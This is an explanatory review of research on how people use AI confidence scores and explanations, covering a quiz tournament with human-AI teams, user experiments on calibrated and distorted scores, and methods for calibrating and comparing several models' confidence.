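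Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That may be too harsh. The chart in the conference version also shows 184 cases in which the humans were right, one AI agreed with them and the other did not. So when a team and one AI disagreed with the other AI, and one side was right, it was the team's side in 184 of 209 cases, or 88%. A team that always kept its answer in these cases would have got 184 right, nearly as many as the 188 the real teams got.

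A warning that "one AI agreeing with you proves little" would have appeared in all 209 cases, and in 184 of them the players were right to keep their answer. To help, an interface would have to give players a way to recognise the other 25.

### What teams went by when the answers differed

The researcher who watched the recordings also noted what each team cited when it revised its answer. The analysis covers 682 revised answers for which the team had a real choice and at least one of the available answers was right. In 375, the two AIs agreed and the team adopted their shared answer. The table shows what teams relied on in the other 307.

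| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 210 (91%) |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| Nothing clear; the choice seemed random | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| An AI's confidence score | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Choosing by confidence therefore worked about as well as choosing at random. Gor and colleagues conclude that scores from different AIs are not comparable. But six right out of 11 is very weak evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 79%, so the scores could have been useless or quite helpful. (The main text of the paper gives 52.3%, which does not match the table in its appendix.)

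Teams may also have used the scores only when they had no better evidence. Those questions would be harder than average, so a low success rate on them would not mean that the scores were bad. A fairer test would check how often the more confident AI was right across all the questions on which the AIs disagreed. The researchers have released their data, so others could run this test.

When teams adopted an answer that both AIs gave, they were right all 375 times, in large part because of how the researchers selected the cases. They left out cases where both AIs gave the same wrong answer and the humans were wrong too, because no right answer was available. The result shows that no team in this analysis gave up a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs shared, but it does not show that two AIs are always right when they agree.

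The paper contradicts itself about this danger. The text says over-reliance rises above 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer, but the breakdown shows none in the 421 decisions where the humans were right and the AIs agreed with each other. In most of those decisions, the AIs also agreed with the humans. The conference version lists only seven cases in which both AIs agreed on a wrong answer when the humans were right, and no team switched in any of them.

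The rate above 10% seems to come from a different situation, in which neither AI supported the humans' right answer. Teams gave up that answer in 8 of 62 such cases (12.9%), and in all eight the AIs also disagreed with each other. Players can apparently lose confidence in a right answer simply because no one else proposes it. The tournament provides almost no evidence about two AIs making the same mistake, which is a serious gap because language models often share errors.

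### Which explanations did players believe?

In one round of the online tournament, Magicarp agreed with the players' first answer with 95% confidence, while another AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, and one said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because it quoted the question itself. That explanation led them to switch to the other AI's answer, which was correct, even though Magicarp had agreed with them and reported higher confidence.

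To find out whether this was typical, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each AI explanation. Software computed 49 of them, such as length, words shared with the question and the presence of quotation marks. GPT-4o rated the other eight, including how well the explanation understood the question and whether it cited specific clues, which the paper calls evidence grounding. The researchers then tested how often each feature, on its own, predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations a team would choose.

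| Feature of the explanation | Predicts whether the AI is right | Predicts the team's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the question | 76% | 56% or less |
| Cites specific clues | 74% | 58% |
| Reasons coherently | 72% | 56% or less |
| Contains quotation marks | 59% or less | 70% |
| Resembles the question in meaning | 59% or less | 66% |

Quotation marks were almost no help in predicting whether the AI was right, compared with always guessing that it was, which would have been correct about 59% of the time. But they were among the best predictors of what players chose. An AI could persuade players by quoting the question, whether or not the quotation supported its answer.

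The principle of grounded explanations follows from the paper's finding that citing specific clues is the only feature near the top of both lists. The left-hand column is based on 3,720 explanations, but the right-hand one on only 90 cases. Evidence grounding ranks ninth among the predictors of players' choices in the conference version, at 58%. That is about 52 of 90, and a coin toss would do at least as well roughly one time in twelve. With 57 features to test, about three would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The tournament is good evidence that explanations citing clues are more often right, but much weaker evidence that players prefer them.

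Even the first of those findings has a weakness, because GPT-4o may have been able to answer many of the questions itself and may have given higher marks to explanations that reached the right answer. Its rating for "understands the question" would then partly measure whether the answer was correct, which is what the rating is supposed to predict. Human raters who did not know the answers would provide a better check.

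The paper also claims that explanations citing specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This is its most direct evidence for the principle, but it gives no statistical test, no counts and no description of the comparison, and it doesn't specify whether 12% means percentage points or a relative increase. Even with those details, the figure could not show that the citations made the difference, because an easy question may make it easier both for an AI to cite a clue and for players to recognise the right answer. Gor and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem.

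### Did teams learn which AIs to trust?

Players received no ratings of the AIs, but they formed opinions as they played. One told a teammate to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". The researchers counted each pick in the draft as a vote, ranked the AIs by popularity, and compared that ranking with their ranking by total points. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. It was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though the online figure is not statistically significant with only eight AIs. The in-person players talked more among themselves about the AIs, which may have helped them judge which were better.

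Teams also seemed to get better at using their AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. Gor and colleagues argue that this rules out blind deference, which would give about 50%, but they do not explain why teams began so far below that level. The conference version gives the final figure as 87.5% instead of 75%. These two percentages would fit seven and six right answers out of eight, so the final round may have included very few disagreements.

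Practice is only one possible reason for the improvement. The tournaments ended with knockout rounds, after weaker teams had dropped out. Each round also had questions on a different theme, and teams could draft different AIs as they went along. Researchers would have to follow the same teams on questions of equal difficulty to separate the effect of practice from these changes.

The principle of collaboration feedback is based on the assumption that a running record would speed up this learning. No team had such a record, so the tournament shows at most that players can form useful opinions without one. TRAILS, an institute that helped fund the study, announced in *QANTA 2026* a second tournament for 27 and 28 June 2026, with mixed teams again and questions that include images. Testing the feedback principle would also require changing the interface, such as by showing a running score for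 each AI to a randomly chosen half of the teams.

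## Does showing an AI's confidence help people judge its answers?

In the quiz tournament, teams chose an answer based on its confidence score only 11 times, too few to show whether such scores help. Controlled experiments show that confidence scores affect when people follow an AI, and that people can learn to read even a distorted score if they quickly find out which answers were right. Whether their decisions become more accurate also depends on what they know and how well they can judge their own answers.

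### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In an early test, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice questions, each participant answered 40 more, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. The AI's confidence closely matched its actual accuracy.

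Participants who saw the score relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The score had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to delegate. Seeing the score therefore led participants to rely more on the answers most likely to be right, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

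The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for participants working alone, and it was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. When the AI was unsure, the participants were often wrong too, so their own answers were no better. When it was sure, they had usually reached the same answer already.

In a hypothetical example, a calibrated AI answers 100 two-choice questions, 50 with 56% confidence and 50 with 94%. Two people each get 66 of the 100 right on their own.

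| Questions | AI right | Person A right | Person B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 56% confidence | 28 | 26 | 35 |
| 50 at 94% confidence | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| Total | 75 | 66 | 66 |

Person B can follow the AI when its confidence is 94% and their own judgement when it is 56%, and get 82 answers right. Person A does best by following the AI every time, and gets 75 right with or without the confidence score. Person A could do better only by knowing which of their own answers to trust. A team can outperform its AI only if the person knows something the AI does not and can tell when that knowledge applies.

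Zhang and colleagues tried to give half the participants an advantage over the AI by withholding a person's marital status from it and telling those participants that it lacked this information. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. In general testing, the AI was 83% accurate without marital status and 84% accurate with it, so knowing it may not have been much of an advantage. The study also had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points from showing confidence.

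### Can people learn to read a distorted score?

A user who notices that an AI is often wrong when it reports 90% confidence can start to trust those answers less. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well 200 online participants did this over 50 trials each.

On each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned whether their judgement was correct, and earned one cent if it was. The animation actually showed equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the answer. The AI was right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answer would give a score of about 50%.

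The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the score. In the reversed version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
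| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They finished as accurate as those with the standard version. Participants struggled much more with the reversed scale. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of that group failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

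Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on log-odds. The odds of an answer being right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person attaches to it, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the person's belief at every level of confidence. The number w is sensitivity, or how much the person's belief changes with the AI's stated confidence. Someone who takes the score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Someone who ignores it has w = 0, and someone who believes the AI less when its stated confidence is higher has a negative w.

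Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8, so they treated 50% as 13% and 80% as 88%. In effect, they had learned to reject answers with a stated confidence below about 66%, though the best cut-off was 75%.

After each trial, the model compares what the person expected with what happened. The error e is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. Two learning rates, α_b and α_w, determine how far the person adjusts:

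new b = b + α_b × e

new w = w + α_w × e × ln(c / (1 − c))

Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. A participant with typical starting values (b = 0.62, w = 0.55) would have judged the answer 86% likely to be right, so the error is −0.86. The average learning rates after a wrong answer in this group were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The participant's b falls to 0.22 and w to 0.46, so they will judge the next answer given with 90% confidence to be 77% likely to be right.

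On the reversed scale, w has to fall below zero. The participants who failed to learn ended with a w of almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped using the score but had not learned to read it backwards. In the model, their learning rate for w after the AI's mistakes was much lower than that of successful learners (0.015 against 0.50). But the researchers estimated these rates from the same choices they used to sort people into learners and non-learners, so the rates mostly describe the difference between the groups rather than explain it.

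The task made learning unusually easy. Participants got feedback within seconds, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. They also saw about 25 AI errors in 50 trials, whereas an AI that is right 95% of the time would have made two or three. Above all, the score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the best cut-off could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

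Even the standard version was not strictly calibrated. Given how the researchers generated the scores, an answer scored at 60% was right about 96% of the time. The experiment shows that people can learn how high a score must be to trust an answer when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones very well. It doesn't show that they can do so when right and wrong answers have similar scores, or when they also have their own opinion to consider.

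### What a few confident mistakes cost

After seeing misleading confidence scores, people can learn to use scores again, but this does not fully undo the damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. For one group, the scores were a good guide throughout. Another group saw the same kind of scores, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had scores of 70% to 100%.

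Those five mistakes reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5 and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%. Afterwards, participants earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the group that had not seen the mistakes. A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question.

The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen five mistakes judged 90% of the answers correctly, close to the 92% for people who had seen none, but they bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). They had apparently relearned how to read the score but were still reluctant to act on it. The results were uneven: people who had seen only three mistakes judged 82% correctly at this stage. Total winnings after the mistakes fell more steadily as the number of mistakes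 rose, from 207 cents with none to 158 with five and 118 with nine.

Dhuliawala and colleagues measure trust in the AI by the size of the bet. But participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet may mean that they doubted their own reading of the score. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it does not show whether the "lasting" effect would still make people wary the next day.

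Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on questions of the other type. A general-purpose assistant that is overconfident about one subject could therefore lead people to rely on it too little in another, where its confidence scores are accurate.

In two experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an underconfident AI was associated with more disuse, which was in turn linked to a smaller gain in accuracy. This fits the lower earnings after right answers with low confidence. However, the researchers inferred the role of disuse from a statistical model and did not vary it directly.

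### Is a calibrated score enough?

Calibrating an AI may not change what people do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared different versions of the same forecasts in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each person saw 20 cases, all with the same version of the forecasts.

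Calibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. It did not significantly change how much people trusted the system or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. But few people would notice an error of 6 or 9 points over 20 cases, so the result does not show that a large miscalibration is harmless.

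A calibrated score can also mislead people because of how it combines with their own confidence. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of cancer on 100 scans, and 60 of the patients have cancer. A radiologist leans towards cancer on 50 of the scans, but only 20 of those patients have it, compared with 40 of the 50 where the radiologist leans against it. This could happen if the radiologist mistakes a harmless feature for a sign of cancer and the AI's score ignores that feature. The AI is still perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist who understandably diagnoses cancer more readily when the AI agrees will be reassured in cases where they are usually wrong.

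Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed the theory behind this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Take two situations, where both the AI and the person are at least as confident of an outcome in the second as in the first. If their confidence is aligned, the outcome is also at least as likely in the second. The alignment error is the largest amount by which this fails:

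max [P(outcome | a, h) − P(outcome | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are the AI's confidence in the two situations, and h and h′ are the person's. For the radiologist, the error is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the error is zero, at least one rule leads to the best possible decisions while treating higher confidence, from either the AI or the person, as a reason to consider the outcome more likely. The theorem does not guarantee that people will find such a rule. Alignment in this sense also does not mean that the person and the AI fail on the same questions, which was the obstacle in the income study.

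Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game and 703 participants in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise their guess.

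Three groups of about 100 players had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. Players in the poorly aligned group tended to see black cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence suggested, and red cards when it held fewer. The third group saw cards biased in the opposite direction. The alignment error was 0.20 in the poorly aligned group, 0.06 in the group that saw a fair sample, and 0.10 in the third group.

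When players had first chosen the less likely colour, the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. This supports the theory, but the researchers varied alignment by changing the players' evidence, so the groups also faced different kinds of misleading rounds. The analysis adjusts for whether the first guess was good, which removes only part of that difference.

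The researchers tried a more practical remedy with a fourth group. They kept the misleading cards but adjusted the AI's scores using data from 302 other players, with a method called multicalibration that takes the players' own confidence into account. This cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players ended with the better guess only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence for that gain was weak in rounds where the first guess had been poor. Designers would need data on their users' confidence to make such an adjustment, and this experiment suggests the benefit would be modest.

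### Should an AI overstate its confidence?

People may also misread accurate probabilities. According to prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk, people tend to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. With the values that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore tested a display that exaggerates the calibrated probability to offset this. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the display shows 90% when the true chance is 80%.

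In both experiments, people's decisions followed these adjusted forecasts more closely than the calibrated ones, although their trust ratings did not change. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better. The decisions about rain had no right answer, because one person may reasonably cancel a picnic at a 30% chance of rain and another at 70%.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) measured accuracy in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how people used advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm and judging incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants knew the advice was about 80% accurate but changed their response only about half the time.

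The researchers trained a model to predict this behaviour, then used it to find the distortion of the AI's confidence that should make people's final answers most accurate. The distortion works on log-odds, much like the model of Li and Steyvers, but the designer applies it before anyone sees the score. It stretches the AI's confidence and sets a minimum for it, without changing which answer the AI recommends.

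In new experiments, the exaggerated scores increased accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings but only 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the American and British participants combined.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped largely because the AI was more accurate than the people. On the painting task, the AI was 90% accurate and people working alone were 64% accurate, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The AI was also more accurate on the other three tasks. If a specialist is more accurate than the AI, exaggerating its confidence could lead them to replace good answers with bad ones.

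The ethical objection is that the display gives people a false number. A patient who sees 95% when the real figure is 75% may decline a second test they would otherwise have wanted. The designer has then decided for them how much risk to accept. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users and say they are not proposing it for practical use.

There is also the practical objection that participants in the earlier study never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the scores were inflated. Someone who every day used an AI that exaggerates its confidence would see it make confident mistakes, which is what damaged trust in the betting experiment. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies, because the earlier one did not examine how behaviour changes over time.

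The best display may also depend on whether people will keep using the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised judging probabilities with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. The researchers showed the same AI's confidence in three ways and concluded that the best-calibrated display is not necessarily the best for learning. A medical school might therefore want a different display from a hospital, though students would still need to know not to take the numbers literally.

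### How AI confidence changes the user's own

A person who is 60% sure of an answer can compare that with an AI's 80% only if the 60% is meaningful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that seeing an AI's confidence can change people's own. They gave 270 participants three sets of 40 income questions. Participants worked alone on the first and third sets and with an AI on the second. The AI was 80% accurate, and its average confidence was about 80%.

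During the second set, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. They stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each question, so the influence must have carried over from earlier questions. Asking people to answer first, as many experiments do, therefore doesn't fully prevent the AI's confidence from influencing theirs. When participants worked alone again, the gap widened slightly but was still smaller than at the start. The shift was weaker among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the third set their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

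Participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, and their accuracy did not change between sets, so most of them became more overconfident as their confidence moved towards 80%. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared in the second and third sets. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated confidence more often failed to adopt its correct answers and made less accurate final decisions. Showing high AI confidence can therefore make people more confident in their own answers and less willing to accept the AI's help.

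The experiment leaves some doubt about why participants' confidence changed. Everyone saw the AI's confidence in the second set, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed with practice alone. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests the change was more than a general rise in confidence. But they might have become less confident anyway, because people with unusually high or low scores on a first measurement often score closer to the average on the next. Assigning some participants to an AI with 60% confidence and others to one with 90% would give a clearer test.

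### Numbers, frequencies and hedges

Designers can express the same confidence as a percentage ("80%"), a frequency ("8 times out of 10"), a hedge ("probably") or a first-person statement of doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."). Gor and colleagues recommend calibrated scores instead of hedging words. The experiments above can't confirm that advice because none of them compared numbers with words. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies, Vodrahalli and colleagues used a marker on a sliding scale, and most of the others used percentages.

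Numbers still have advantages over words. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, and neither can easily compare it with their own confidence. A number also lets people set their own threshold, which is hard to do with "probably" because it could describe both 60% and 99%. Someone choosing a film might accept a recommendation at 60%, while a pharmacist checking a dose might want 99%.

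These advantages disappear if the confidence score is inaccurate. A chatbot that attaches "95%" to answers that are right 70% of the time misleads its users, whereas "probably" would have been vague but correct. The argument for replacing hedges with scores therefore applies only to scores that someone has checked against results.

A hedge can also have good discrimination. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure" mainly when it is wrong, users who get regular feedback might learn to check those answers, much as participants in the dot experiment learned where to set a cutoff on a distorted scale. First-person wording may also work better than an impersonal phrase such as "it is unclear", which a reader could take to mean that nobody knows the answer, not just that the assistant is unsure. Both possibilities need testing, since the dot experiment used only numbers.

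Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. They also specified that the number referred to the AI's record on similar people, which "80%" alone doesn't explain. But rounding to tenths loses information, since 95% and 99% both become 10 out of 10. For an AI that is nearly always right, giving the number of errors out of 100 ("1 in 100" or "5 in 100") would preserve the difference.

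## How can several AIs' confidence be put on one scale?

A quiz team that sees 93% beside one AI's answer and 87% beside another's needs to know whether the answer with the higher score is more likely to be right. Gor and colleagues recommend putting AIs' scores on one scale, especially for questions on which the AIs disagree. A designer can do this by testing each AI on questions with known answers and replacing each raw score with the share of answers the AI got right at that score. Each score is then accurate on its own, but the team still can't tell from the scores which AI to believe when the two disagree, because that depends on how their mistakes overlap.

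### Why "90%" from two AIs need not mean the same

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives formulas for three kinds of confidence score:

- Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right.
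- Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to pₘ of the answer's m tokens, or exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ)/m].
- Votes between samples come from asking the model the same question n times. If f of its answers match the most common one, the score is f/n.

Suppose a model answers "Clara Schumann" in three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90%. Its token probability is 74%. If seven of ten repeated answers are "Clara Schumann", its vote score is 70%. The same model might write "95%" when asked for its confidence.

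The three numbers measure different things. Token probability reflects how likely the model is to write those exact words, so it can fall when the same answer can be worded several ways. Votes show how consistently the model answers, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times out of ten. Stated confidence is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

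A model's measured confidence can also depend on which answer letters are counted. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, took token probabilities from Jais, a small model adapted for Arabic. On Arabic multiple-choice questions, Jais often gave an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. Counting only the Latin letters captured 48% of the model's probability, while counting both alphabets captured 93%. The two methods gave different top answers on 35% of the questions.

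### How well calibrated is stated confidence?

Many companies do not release their models' token probabilities, so designers often have to use the confidence a model states in its answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, such as school science.

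ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. It used the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

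That does not prove all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.21, worse than the random guesser. The verdict on Flash-Lite still holds, because a perfectly calibrated model should not score above 0.25.

Comparing newer models' confidence scores can lead a user to pick the less reliable answer. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models from six companies answer 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, but it was right only 83% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over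 formatting, such as how a date was written.

The pattern varies by task as well as by model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, on a test of filling gaps in proofs, the error at the highest confidence level was 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

### Fitting a map from score to accuracy

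To put several AIs on one scale, a designer can fit a separate conversion, or map, for each:

1. Collect questions with known answers, of the kind users will ask, that played no part in building the AI.
2. Run each AI exactly as users will meet it, and record its raw score and whether it was right.
3. Use some of the questions to fit a map from raw score to accuracy.
4. Check the map on the remaining questions.
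5. Fit it again when the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

Three kinds of map are common. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, T. If c is the raw confidence and c′ the converted one,

ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. For multiple-choice questions, the designer instead divides the model's log-score z for each option by T, so that the probability of option k becomes

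exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the options. In both versions, the designer chooses the T that gives the known outcomes the highest probability. For an AI that states 98% and is right 82% of the time, T is about 2.6, and the same map turns a stated 90% into about 70%.

Because temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, it cannot correct an AI that is nearly always wrong when it states 50%. Platt scaling can, because it has both a scale a and a shift b:

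ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = a × s + b

Here s is the raw score or its log-odds. With log-odds, the formula has the same form as Li and Steyvers' learning model.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows why the shift matters. A model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine conjectures, or about 10%. Even so, a conjecture it resolved had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than one it did not. Platt scaling with a = 1.7 and b = −3.2, values chosen here to fit the published results, brings the estimates close to the outcomes.

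| Average estimate | After Platt scaling | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | 2 of 42 (5%) |
| 62.1% | 9% | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| 72.4% | 17% | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| 82.5% | 36% | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The table shows how the method works, but it can't show how well this map would predict new results, because it has only nine successes and all of them were used to choose a and b.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers at each of four scores, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and gets 50, 66, 62 and 85 right. The third result is lower than the second, so the method merges the two and converts both 70% and 80% to 64%. This flexibility helps when the errors follow no simple curve, but with few questions the conversion will partly reflect chance.

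All of these methods need fairly large test sets. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 answers at a given confidence score, the uncertainty in that 90% is roughly 6 percentage points either way. With 400 answers, it falls to 3.

### Checking the map, and when it stops working

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and computes

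ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. If an AI gives 50 answers at 90% and gets 40 right, and 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The result depends on the choice of bins, so testers should compare AIs using the same ones.

ECE measures only calibration, so testers pair it with AUROC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Mariya measured both for two small open models, fitting the temperature on half the questions and testing it on the other half.

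| Model and questions | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Recalibrating with one number per model and question set removed most of the calibration error. But afterward, almost all of Jais's Arabic answers had a confidence of about 27% to 35%, close to the accuracy of guessing, so the scores were accurate but nearly useless for finding errors. Qwen's English scores were more informative. Its error rate was 10% on the 20% of questions where it was most confident, compared with 44% overall. Recalibration can't create this kind of information because it keeps answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does.

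The table also shows why designers have to refit the map for new questions. Qwen needed a different temperature for each set of questions, though the sets differed in subject and difficulty as well as language. Fable 5's map would have changed too, because when Sánchez mixed irrelevant documents with the relevant ones, its accuracy on answers given with at least 90% confidence fell from 95% to 89%, while its confidence hardly changed. Fitting a map on easy questions is especially risky because models tend to be underconfident on them. The map would then raise scores on hard questions too, where they are already too high.

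*GRACE* (2025) has more suitable test material for a quiz AI. Expert writers produced questions much like the tournament's tossups, and people and models competed to answer them. GRACE's measure, CalScore, compares models against the human responses, so a model scores well by being right earlier and more confidently than people while avoiding confident mistakes. ECE doesn't use the human responses, so a wrong answer given at 90% confidence counts the same whether every human player already knew the right answer or none did.

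### Why separate calibration is not enough

Suppose AI A always states 90%, AI B always states 80%, and both are perfectly calibrated. They give the same answer on 80% of questions, and 97% of those shared answers are right. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Questions | A right | B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 800 | 776 | 776 | 24 |
| A and B disagree | 200 | 124 | 24 | 52 |
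| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 76 |

When A and B disagree, A is right 62% of the time and B 12%. The user has to choose between them only on these 200 questions, where the screen shows 90 for A and 80 for B, although A is about five times as likely to be right. A user who thinks the two answers are almost equally good may pick B's because it sounds more familiar.

The two scores in these cases add up to 170%, so they cannot both be right as probabilities. When a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of two different answers should add up to at most 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies this requirement to a single model's confidence in alternative answers.

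The user also can't use the scores to work out the odds of each AI being right when they disagree. Another pair of AIs with the same scores of 90% and 80% might agree on 70% of questions and always be right when they agree. On the other 30%, A would be right 67% of the time and B 33%, or two to one.

The designer therefore has to fit the map on disagreements as well. This means running both AIs on the same questions, picking out those where their answers differ, and counting how often A, B or neither was right. If the scores vary, a formula like the one for Platt scaling can include both scores, a and b:

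ln(P(A right) / P(B right)) = k + u × ln(a / (1 − a)) − v × ln(b / (1 − b))

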